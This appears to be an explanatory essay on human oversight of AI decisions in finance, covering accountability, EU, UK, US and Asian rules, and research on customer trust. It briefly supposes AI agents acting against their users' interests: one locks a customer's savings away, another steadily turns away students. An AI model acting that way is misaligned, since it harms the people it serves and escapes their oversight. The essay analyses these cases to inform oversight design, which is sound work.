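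One of her cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes. Yet Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on that type of aircraft, but not on this one. Two of the three pilots had also spent most of their careers monitoring automated planes, so they had less practice flying without automation.

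Green describes a similar pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had said that the technology was wrong 96% of the time. An underwriter who signs a loan that a faulty model recommended could be just as exposed to blame. Her name is on the file, while the product owner who chose the model's target and the vendor who supplied the model are harder for an outsider to identify.

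Operators do not always take the blame. Elish contrasts Flight 447 with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technician had no way to see the malfunction, and inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault by the time the public heard of it. The finance cases in the previous section look more like the Therac-25 case, because regulators investigated slowly and pursued the companies rather than the staff who reviewed accounts or loans. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised event. An AI agent that emptied thousands of accounts overnight might create such a zone. She studies public blame rather than legal liability, so her cases do not show that courts would hold the underwriter responsible.

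Someone who wants a person to approve each decision can reply that a reviewer should at least answer for her own checks. That seems fair if she had the time, information and authority to do them properly, but it doesn't make her responsible for the model. The argument instead supports making a named person answerable for the whole system. Someone must still be answerable as models become more capable, but a reviewer can realistically prevent fewer of the errors in the decisions she signs.

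### A hearing for the refused applicant

The respect argument concerns what a lender owes the applicant herself, whether or not anyone is to blame.

1. Refusing someone credit can seriously affect her life.
2. Whoever makes such a decision owes her a hearing, in which she can give her side and receive an answer.
3. A hearing is genuine only if the listener can change the outcome.
4. Software cannot give such a hearing.
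5. Therefore, a lender must provide a person with the authority to change its decision.

The most contestable premise is that a lender, which is not a court, owes the applicant a hearing at all. Hearings cost money, which other borrowers may end up paying, and they favour applicants who argue well. Green cites Huq for the view that a general right to human decisions may be inadvisable, and Binns for the view that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision calls for ethical and contextual analysis.

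These two views are compatible, and together they suggest in reply that the duty to give a hearing may depend on the stakes and on how much the person's circumstances matter. A customer whose £20 card payment is blocked by mistake needs a quick correction. Someone who loses access to all her accounts for two weeks, as some Wells Fargo customers did, has a much stronger claim to a hearing. An appeal after the decision could satisfy that claim, so the respect argument does not require anyone to approve the decision beforehand. Green objects that appeals put the burden on people already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal.

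If the lender with the faultless model reverses a refusal after a hearing, it makes a loan that will default, but hearings that never change anything aren't genuine. The person who hears Ruth's case can resolve this by changing the loan's terms. She could offer Ruth a smaller loan, accept a guarantor or delay the first payment, and the model might correctly predict that Ruth would repay on those terms.

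As software becomes more capable, it is harder to maintain that it cannot give a person a hearing. A language model can ask Ruth why she missed a payment, take her answer into account and explain the result, and a lender could authorise it to change the terms. Some applicants might prefer that to a hurried clerk. Defenders of the premise can no longer base it on software's limits, but they can say that a hearing means nothing unless the listener takes responsibility for the answer. The respect argument then depends partly on the accountability argument.

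### Tracking and tracing

The pilots and Omar show that being in the loop may give a person little useful control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start with autonomous weapons and the worry that a soldier might be "in control" only in the sense of pressing a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing, which they intend for civilian systems too.

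Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so its behaviour would change accordingly if those reasons or the relevant facts were different. The philosophers adapt this idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. One of their examples is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It seemed to work, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

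For a loan, tracking would require at least two things to hold across a wide range of cases:

- If Ruth could not afford the repayments, the lender would refuse her.
- If she could afford them, the lender would not refuse her on that ground.

Earnest's use of college default rates is an example of poor tracking, because an applicant would have lost the same points however reliable a borrower she was. A statistical model will never satisfy such conditions perfectly, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people must decide how reliable is enough.

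*Meaningful human control* (2021) explains that tracing requires at least one person who designs or interacts with the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour and possible effects. Responsibility may trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash he was too drunk to avoid, because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to groups. A pilot should check beforehand that the aircraft's systems will let him do his duty, but if the designers failed to understand the system properly, responsibility may trace back to them. This partly answers Elish, because it directs attention beyond the nearest operator. Betterment arguably failed the tracing condition for years, because its engineers and compliance staff did not reliably talk to each other.

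Neither condition requires a person to approve every decision. The lender with the faultless model could satisfy both if its designers understood it well, and Ruth would still have nobody to talk to. So the account helps more with accountability than with respect. It also doesn't guarantee good aims, as the paper proposing it acknowledges. Schwab's software responded closely to reasons, but according to the SEC, they were the firm's reasons for wanting revenue. Critics could say these weren't the relevant moral reasons, but then applying the account depends heavily on who decides which reasons are relevant.

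The philosopher Veluwenkamp raises a deeper problem. A borrower's inability to afford a loan may be a reason for anyone to refuse it. If so, a system that responds to this fact could be responding to everybody's reasons at once, and tracking cannot identify who is responsible. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* and reply that many reasons belong to roles. A credit officer has a duty to consider affordability because of her position, and the system tracks her reasons in that capacity. They accept that this limits the account to cases where someone holds such a role.

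### Control over agents

AI agents make oversight even harder because they take many small steps. A person who approves every step saves little work, but one who reviews only the overall pattern may discover harm too late. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a sound reason for declining each meeting, such as a scheduling conflict or an unfamiliar requester, but over a week it disproportionately turns away students, whom the leader is committed to supporting.

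An agent that manages Ruth's savings could go wrong in the same way. Each transfer to a fixed-term account earns her a little more interest and looks sensible in the log. But after two months, all her money is locked away when she needs the deposit for her flat, because the agent responds to the immediate reason for each transfer and fails to track her larger plan.

Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge should do more work before the agent starts. She would write down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh in unclear cases, and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards, she would inspect what it did and revise the instructions. Ruth's might include instructions to keep £10,000 available until she buys the flat and to ask her before locking up any money for more than a month. This is a philosophical proposal, and it still depends on her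 anticipating what matters and the agent following her instructions.

Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets an agent's instructions must answer for what follows, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Their example is a professional who deploys an agent for her own work. In retail finance, the same reasoning could make a customer responsible because she accepted an app's default settings. She would then be in a moral crumple zone, blamed for the failures of a system she had little control over. The bank that wrote those settings had a much better opportunity to take precautions, because it could have tested them on thousands of accounts before she saw them.

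## What counts as real human involvement in law and regulation

A bank can put an employee's name on every decision without giving her any influence over it. Legislators and regulators who want human involvement therefore need a way to check whether she has that influence. Their tests differ, but most of their criteria fall under three conditions.

- **Authority:** the reviewer can change the outcome, in practice as well as on paper.
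- **Information:** she can see enough about the customer and the system's output to judge whether the output is right.
- **Time:** she has long enough to use that information.

Suppose Ruth's underwriter is allowed to reverse any refusal, but must write a page of justification and get her manager's signature each time, while agreeing with the model takes one click. The underwriter formally has full authority, but much less in practice. She also lacks information if she sees only a score, and lacks time if she has a minute to read a forty-page file.

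The three conditions describe what a reviewer is able to do. An underwriter who meets all of them may still catch no errors, and none of the rules below requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors.

### How a credit score became a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the customer, if national or EU law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the customer can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

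The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since a lender could employ someone just to approve automated decisions. The EU's data protection regulators tried to close it in guidelines from 2018. They wrote that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying an automated profile without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The guidelines cover authority and information explicitly, but only imply that the person needs enough time to consider the data.

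Another loophole arises when two companies share the work. SCHUFA, the main German credit bureau, calculates how likely a person is to repay and sells this score to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained the method only in general terms, claimed trade secrecy for the weights, and argued that it merely supplied information to the lenders, who made the decisions. The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), which reasoned roughly as follows in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

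1. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects.
2. SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically, so the main dispute was whether a score is a decision at all.
3. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the term is broad enough to include the calculation of a probability about a person.
4. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders draw "strongly" on the score, and that a low one leads to refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore affects the applicant significantly by itself.
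5. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender how the score worked, and the lender usually does not know. SCHUFA, which does know, would not have to tell her.

The result depends heavily on the fourth step. As the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU took the description of lenders' behaviour from the referring court. It did not measure how often lenders departed from the score, or state how often they would have to for the score to stop being a decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* infers that human involvement at the banks made no difference, because staff followed the scores in almost every case.

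*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, stresses that the ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. A firm breaks it by automating a decision without a valid exception, even if no customer objects. According to Michalsons, another law firm, the CJEU left the German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed SCHUFA's scoring.

The ruling puts duties on the bureau, which understands the score but cannot grant the loan. If Ruth lived in Germany, an employee at the bureau could correct a mistake in her score, but she would still need someone at the bank to reconsider the refusal.

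### Oversight as a design requirement

Article 22 applies to decisions about individuals, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 governs the design of "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The credit category excludes fraud detection, and the list of high-risk uses omits robo-advice, motor insurance and ordinary bank chatbots. The car loan is the only one of Ruth's five encounters with financial AI that clearly falls under Article 14.

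Developers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. Developers must also enable them to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for a person to decide on.

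That is an unusually direct reference to psychology in a statute, but requiring awareness is a modest demand. A developer might argue that a training module or an on-screen warning is enough, even if reviewers catch no more errors. Article 26 also requires firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The text doesn't specify a workload, but a lender that gave its reviewers far too little time would struggle to claim that it supported them.

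Article 14 also does not require a person to approve each loan, and someone on the loop may be enough. A lender that relies on such a person must still comply with Article 22 for each refusal. The high-risk duties were due to apply to credit and insurance in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

### The British test for meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, as in credit scoring.

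A British lender no longer has to meet one of the three exceptions before refusing loans by software alone. It must tell the customer about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as the health records that would explain Ruth's missed payments.

The change makes a token reviewer less useful to a lender. Under the old rule, a reviewer who counted as genuine exempted the lender from a near-ban. Now the reviewer exempts the lender only from the safeguards, which a lender with a decent appeals process may provide anyway.

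Ministers can define "meaningful" further by regulation. *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, predates the Act but contains a fairly detailed test. Reviewers must weigh the system's recommendation, all the available input data and other relevant factors. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The ICO warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

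This gives Omar, the reviewer who never disagreed with a model in ten years, a possible defence. Notes showing what he checked in each file would support it. Without them, his record of agreement would count against him.

### What senior managers answer for

British financial regulation adds duties that apply whether or not anyone reviewed a particular decision. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for particular areas of a firm. A formal statement sets out each manager's areas, and the manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in them.

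When a model harms customers, the regulator can hold a senior manager liable under the main statute only if it shows that the firm broke a rule in her area and that she failed to take steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. A case that didn't involve AI gives an idea of how this works. TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined the former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to oversee the outsourcing. He had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure that the bank tested them. A manager who accepts a vendor's word about a credit model could face much the same criticism.

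Mills used his five roles to assess how well both regimes would work as the human role changes. He judged that the Senior Managers Regime works while people are operators, collaborators or consultants, although consultants may already need to challenge the system's output effectively. The regime becomes more complex to apply when people only approve what the system has prepared. When they only observe, accountability "remains clear but harder to exercise", because meaningful control is difficult to evidence.

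The firm's records will always name a responsible manager, but the reasonable-steps standard lets her argue that no reasonable check would have revealed the fault. That argument becomes more plausible the more opaque the system is and the more it drifts after launch. Mills says the regulator may be unable to identify who was in fact responsible for the outcomes of AI decisions.

The Consumer Duty becomes harder to meet at the same two stages. An agent may make thousands of small decisions about a customer's savings after she has consented once. The firm may be unable to show that she understood what the agent was doing, and she may lose money before she notices. Mills thinks that more transparent models and better assurance tools, such as continuous checks after launch, could ease the pressure on senior managers. His assessment is a forecast based on submissions and interviews, with few enforcement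 cases to test it against. No responding firm argued for changing the accountability model, but respondents wanted to know which steps would count as reasonable.

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance that senior managers need. The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the FCA document contains 20 brief case studies and creates no new requirements. The FCA found that firms that use AI safely tend to define in advance who oversees a system and what triggers escalation to a person.

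The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA contrasts meaningful oversight with box-ticking. Some firms had launched AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them, so when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise them or challenge decisions. The regulator also plans to require more of firms that use AI agents. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports the FCA's position that agents need continuous assurance and that firms must report near-misses as well as significant failures.

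In *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, an opinion piece for the trade magazine Investment Week, Rundle (2026) complains that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. The complaint is partly fair, because a manager who copies the good examples has evidence that she took reasonable steps but no assurance that they were enough. But a fixed list of steps would soon go out of date, and a firm could complete it and still neglect its customers.

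### American rules without a right to a reviewer

US federal law gives a refused borrower a right to reasons for the decision, but no general right to have a person reconsider it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant within 30 days and give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, either at once or on request. Telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but this did not change the duty to give reasons, which comes from the statute and the regulation.

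When a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, the American Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to tell them that the credit bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. SCHUFA made essentially the same argument in its defense, and the CJEU rejected it.

Bank regulators have paid more attention to the people who check models than to those who check decisions. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance calling for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. Under the guidance, effective challenge depended on these people's incentives, competence and influence. Influence resembles authority, and competence is partly a matter of information, but the challenge concerns the model as a whole, so a validator could meet the standard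 without seeing Ruth's application. In April 2026 the regulators replaced this guidance with a version that excludes generative AI and AI agents. Banks must still manage the risks of those systems, but with less specific direction.

The rules for American brokers come closer to requiring a human in the loop. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, generally requires a qualified supervisor to approve a retail communication, meaning one that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, before the firm uses it. A message to a single client counts as correspondence, which the firm must supervise but need not approve in advance. A brochure that an AI drafts for thousands of clients would therefore usually need a supervisor's approval, while a chatbot's one-off answer might not, even though the brochure is far easier to check. FINRA confirmed in 2024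 that its rules apply to generative AI as to any other technology. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a proposal that would have made firms eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology that steers investors.

California's new privacy rules on automated decisions, which firms must comply with from January 2027, contain the clearest American definition of human involvement. A review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules cover lending in principle, but the underlying privacy law exempts much of the data that banks handle under federal privacy law.

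### Generative AI in Hong Kong and Singapore

Hong Kong is stricter about chatbots. In August 2024 its banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, told banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of using generative AI with customers, to retain control and make sure the output is accurate and not misleading. Where practicable, banks should also let customers opt out or ask for a person to intervene. Where that isn't practicable, they should offer a way to have the decision reviewed.

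The Securities and Futures Commission, which regulates investment firms there, followed in November 2024. It treats investment recommendations and advice from a language model as high-risk, and expects a person to check the facts in the output before it reaches the client. If Ruth's chatbot worked under such a rule, an employee would have a chance to notice the missing ninety-day penalty. But if an employee has to check every answer first, the chatbot becomes a drafting tool for staff and loses much of its speed. That may explain why the banking regulator limited its expectation to the early stage, though it set no end date for that stage.

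Singapore has no comparable general requirement. In 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore published principles that make firms accountable for AI they buy as well as AI they build, and encourage them to let customers appeal and request reviews. In November 2025 it consulted on guidelines that would have firms match their controls, including human oversight, to the risk of each use. A bank could then decide that a chatbot needs a reviewer if it discusses pensions but not if it just explains opening hours.

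| Rules | Authority | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Required | Required | Implied |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Required | Required, including the system's limits | Implied by the duty to support overseers |
| UK 2025 Act, with the ICO's guidance | Required | Required | Implied |
| US federal lending rules | No reviewer required | No reviewer required | No reviewer required |
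| California, from January 2027 | Required | Required | Implied |
| Hong Kong, generative AI | Required in the cases above | Implied by the duty to check accuracy | Implied |
| Singapore | Depends on risk | Depends on risk | Depends on risk |

### A clerk, a queue and a batch of denials

Of these conditions, the rules are least explicit about time for review, which is also the easiest for a firm to cut. Its importance depends on the case.

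If a clerk refuses 196 of 200 applicants with low bureau scores, the score itself probably counts as the decision under SCHUFA, because a low score leads to refusal 98% of the time. The clerk might have phoned every applicant and found four whose circumstances justified a loan, or might have refused everyone except four friends of the branch manager. The CJEU's test treats both cases the same because it depends on how strongly the score determines the result. The ICO's guidance distinguishes them because only the clerk who phoned applicants can show that she assessed each file. The CJEU's approach is harder for a lender to evade with paperwork, while the ICO's is fairer to a reviewer who agrees with a good model for good reasons.

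An underwriter who signs 400 loans in an eight-hour day averages 72 seconds on each, which seems too short to consider all the relevant data. But she could spend 20 seconds on each of 360 simple files and nine minutes on each of the other 40. Her review of those 40 might well be meaningful, while the quality of her review of the 360 depends on who sorted the files. If the model sorted them, its most confident mistakes will be among the files she barely reads. A regulator would therefore learn more from the time she spends on each file, and from how the files reach her, than from her daily total.

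The health insurer Cigna is a more extreme case. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the American news organisation ProPublica reported on a system called PxDx, which checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one that Cigna accepted for the test or procedure. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed the denial, often in a batch and without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents.

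That comes to about 100 hours. At five minutes a claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of nearly 80 doctors working full time for the same two months. ProPublica noted that insurance laws and regulations in many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it used PxDx, a simple code-matching tool, to speed up payment for routine, relatively low-cost tests and procedures, and that most claims that went through it were paid automatically. It added that nobody was refused care, because the review took place after treatment.

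Cigna's reply is relevant to how much harm the system did, and ProPublica's figures do not show how many of the denials were wrong. But patients could still face a bill, and Cigna had projected that only about 5% of them would appeal. On paper, the doctors had the authority to approve a claim and could have opened the file. A firm could also argue that its doctors exercised their judgment earlier, when they decided which diagnoses justified which tests. Those decisions gave them some control over the system, but they cannot replace a review of the individual patient where the law requires one.

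Some European rules would not cover such a system. The AI Act's insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies but does not mention claims, and a tool that only matches codes under rules written by people may not count as AI. But Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated processing of any kind, so an insurer in the EU whose doctors spent a second on each denial would find it very hard to argue that a person had made the decision.

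## How automated advisers gain and lose trust

Rules on human involvement govern what happens inside a firm, and customers see almost none of it. A borrower cannot tell whether the underwriter who reviewed her loan spent nine minutes on the file or twenty seconds. She has to decide how much to rely on an automated service using other evidence, such as the mistakes she has seen it make, the way it talks to her, and the name of the bank that runs it. Some of these are poor guides to the quality of the service.

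### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude. Ruth trusts her robo-adviser if she believes it will serve her well and she is willing to depend on it. Reliance is behaviour, and she relies on it when she invests as it recommends. Trustworthiness is a property of the service, and depends on whether the advice is good and the firm behind it deals honestly. Schwab's clients could trust their portfolios completely while the firm, according to the SEC, was deciding how much of their money to hold in cash to suit its own revenue.

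Trust and reliance often go together, but *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) points out that people may trust advice without following it, or follow it without much trust. The paper cites a survey of American adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year. About 18% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT or Claude, and 32% had consulted a professional, but respondents had far less confidence in the AI tools than in the professionals. People who can't afford an adviser may well rely on a free source they don't fully trust.

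Trust also has at least two parts, a belief that the adviser is competent and a feeling that it cares about the customer. Ruth may think a brusque adviser knows his job and still feel that he has no interest in her. She may feel well looked after by the chatbot that misinformed her about her fixed-term account, because it answered patiently at midnight.

More trust is not always better for the customer. Suppose a robo-adviser makes 100 recommendations, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. One customer cannot tell them apart and follows 80% of them. The firm then gives the adviser a warmer voice, and she follows 90%. Another customer can sometimes spot bad advice.

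| Customer | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Share of followed advice that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 80% of everything | 56 | 24 | 70% |
| Follows 90% of everything | 63 | 27 | 70% |
| Follows 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones | 63 | 12 | 84% |

The warmer voice has raised the first customer's trust and reliance, but her discrimination, the gap between how often she follows right and wrong advice, is still zero. She now follows seven more good recommendations and three more bad ones. The change leaves her worse off if a bad recommendation, such as locking away the deposit for a flat, does more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times as much harm as a good one does good. The other customer follows only 75 recommendations, fewer than the first customer did even before the change, and does better. She is closer to appropriate reliance, which means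 following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

### Seeing the algorithm make a mistake

Psychologists first studied trust in automated advice mainly through forecasting. Algorithm aversion, a term Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularized in 2015, is the tendency to prefer a human's advice to equally good or better advice from an algorithm. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) recounts their finding that people often abandoned an algorithm after seeing it err, even when its mistakes were similar to a human's or fewer.

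Dietvorst and Bharti suggested in 2020 that people sometimes prefer a human to an algorithm with a smaller average error partly because each extra unit of error bothers them less as errors grow. Suppose someone's dissatisfaction equals the square root of the error. An algorithm that is always wrong by 4 points leaves her with a dissatisfaction of 2. A human who is exactly right half the time and wrong by 10 points the other half has a larger average error, 5 points, but her average dissatisfaction is only about 1.6. She prefers the human because he is sometimes exactly right.

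Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Both findings can be true. Reviewing this work in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) note that people are quite willing to rely on algorithms they haven't seen make mistakes. A new customer might therefore start with a good deal of trust and lose it after the first visible failure.

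In investing, however, visible failures don't reliably indicate bad advice. A sensible portfolio for a thirty-year plan will lose money in some years, and a customer who treats the first loss as an error may sell at the worst moment. Ruth's robo-adviser gave her bad advice when it put most of her savings into shares, because she needed the money in two years. But if shares rise in the first year, she has no reason to doubt the advice, and her trust may well grow.

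Dietvorst and his colleagues also found, in their 2018 work, that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output. A robo-adviser can easily offer this, for example by letting customers move a slider towards more or less risk. But a feature that makes customers comfortable with a service may also make their results worse. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) cites early evidence from an AI-powered investment adviser. Its customers acted on its recommendations, but the more they intervened, the worse their risk-adjusted returns tended to be. This correlation does not show that intervening lowered returns, since nervous or overconfident customers may both intervene more and invest badly.

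### Beliefs and tastes

A customer who avoids algorithms may think they give worse advice or may simply dislike dealing with them. Antoniou adapted a model from research on gender discrimination to separate these two motives.

An evaluator has to judge an answer whose true quality she cannot see. She starts with a belief about the average quality of answers from that kind of source, μ_H for humans and μ_A for algorithms. She then reads the answer, which gives her a signal s about its quality. Her estimate is a weighted average of the two:

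(τ_q μ + τ_η s) / (τ_q + τ_η)

Here τ_q is the precision of her prior belief and τ_η the precision of the signal, so the more she can learn from the answer itself, the less her prior belief counts. She accepts the answer if her estimate is higher than c, her distaste for the source. To find her aversion, subtract c from her estimate for each source and compare the results when the signal is the same. The signal cancels out, which leaves:

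aversion = [τ_q / (τ_q + τ_η)] × (μ_H − μ_A) + (c_A − c_H)

Suppose Ruth expects human advice to score 7 out of 10 and a chatbot's to score 5, and her distaste for chatbots adds 0.5 points to her aversion. She then sees evidence that the two give equally good advice. If that evidence is as precise as her prior belief, her aversion is ½ × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. If it is nine times as precise, her aversion falls to 0.7. Even perfect evidence would leave her aversion at 0.5, because evidence about quality cannot remove a distaste. A firm could therefore reduce customers' aversion by showing them a good record if it comes mostly from beliefs, but would have to offer them a person if it comes from taste.

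Antoniou tested this in March 2025 with 349 people in the United Kingdom. Each judged five answers to economic questions, three correct and two incorrect, and earned 50p for every accurate judgment. Some participants had questions with clear mathematical answers, and others had policy questions that called for more judgment. Antoniou presented the same answers as coming from economists to some participants, as coming from AI chatbots to others, and without a source to the rest.

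The experiment measured net votes, the number of answers a participant judged correct minus the number judged incorrect. Answers labelled as coming from economists received 0.26 more net votes than those labelled as coming from chatbots on the policy questions, and 0.12 fewer on the mathematical questions. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment produced no evidence of aversion from either source.

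The study is fairly weak evidence that aversion is absent. Antoniou calculated that it had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect on the policy questions. The result may also be specific to the task. Antoniou suggests that aversion could matter more when people delegate a decision and may regret it, and that people who distrust economists would not show the usual preference for a human expert.

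On the mathematical questions, participants who saw answers labeled as coming from an economist or a chatbot gave about one more net vote than those who saw no label. Changing one judgment from incorrect to correct adds two net votes, so the label led people to accept about half an answer more out of five. This comparison was outside the main hypotheses, and the group without a label had only 38 people. Still, it is relevant to the 100 recommendations because it suggests that a label can raise acceptance of the same advice.

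### Giving up the decision

Customers may also object to losing control. Schaap and his colleagues tested how much this matters by telling people how an algorithm and a human expert differed, then asking them to choose between the two. In their first study, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income. Each adviser promised a return of either 3% or 21%, and either made a recommendation for the participant to approve or invested the money automatically. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

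The average was 3.75, not significantly different from the midpoint of 4. Increasing the algorithm's promised return from 3% to 21% raised the average from 2.57 to 4.97, while giving participants the final say over the algorithm raised it only from 3.49 to 3.99. In the second study, 210 people received a real pound to invest. The promised return again had a large effect, but having the final say had no significant effect.

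The third study asked 210 people to choose whether a human or an algorithm would find them a date. This time, having the final say over the algorithm made more difference than its accuracy. The average response rose from 2.66 to 4.36 when people kept the final say, and from 2.89 to 4.19 when the algorithm's stated accuracy rose from 75% to 95%. Participants also slightly preferred the human. Schaap and colleagues conclude that people weigh control against results, and that the balance depends on the kind of decision.

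The investment studies probably understate how much control matters to customers. A return of 21% is seven times as high as 3%, a gap large enough to outweigh the right to approve a trade. With a smaller gap, control might have mattered more. People may also care less about control over one pound than over a pension. Participants were also told the expected return as a fact, though an honest adviser could only estimate it.

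In a survey, by contrast, people were less willing to use AI that left them less control. For the FCA's *AI Consumer Research* (2026), the polling firm Yonder questioned 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts in April 2026. It found that 36% would probably or definitely use AI that reviews their accounts and makes recommendations, 30% would use AI that acts but asks permission each time, and 20% would use AI that acts by itself within goals set in advance. Unlike the experiments, the survey question did not offer people a better return for giving up control. Many of those who refused might therefore accept an autonomous service if they expected it to make them noticeably richer, or if they saw friends do well with it.

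### Voice, style and personality

The way an adviser talks can affect trust even when the advice does not change. Kapadia and her co-authors tested this with 285 American adults and eight financial decisions. They started with an AI-style answer to each decision, then rewrote it by hand twice, once in the style of a certified financial planner and once in the style of an online community. The facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation stayed the same. Some participants saw correct labels on the answers, some saw false labels, and others saw none.

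Style had broader effects than labels. It strongly affected how people rated the message and how safe they thought the advice was, while the planner's label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. People also preferred the planner's style when they saw no labels. Kapadia and colleagues observe that anyone can reproduce a professional manner without the expertise, review or accountability that customers associate with it. A language model can do so at almost no cost.

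These effects are modest. Style, label and the type of decision together explained only 10% to 15% of the variation in people's overall judgment of the advice, their trust in it and their willingness to follow it. Adding participants' own ratings of the message, the risks and the source raised this to 76% for trust and 83% for willingness to follow it. But people gave all these ratings in one sitting, and someone who likes an answer tends to rate it highly on everything. The participants were also unusually familiar with AI, since about two-thirds had already used it for their own finances.

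Personality had a more worrying effect in an experiment by Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* They ran it in October and November 2024 with Llama-3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. Each participant read a short story about an investor and played that investor while the model asked about their preferences. The participant then discussed four stocks with the model and ranked them. A financial expert had already ranked the stocks by how well they suited the investor, and the researchers measured the agreement between the two rankings with a correlation from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

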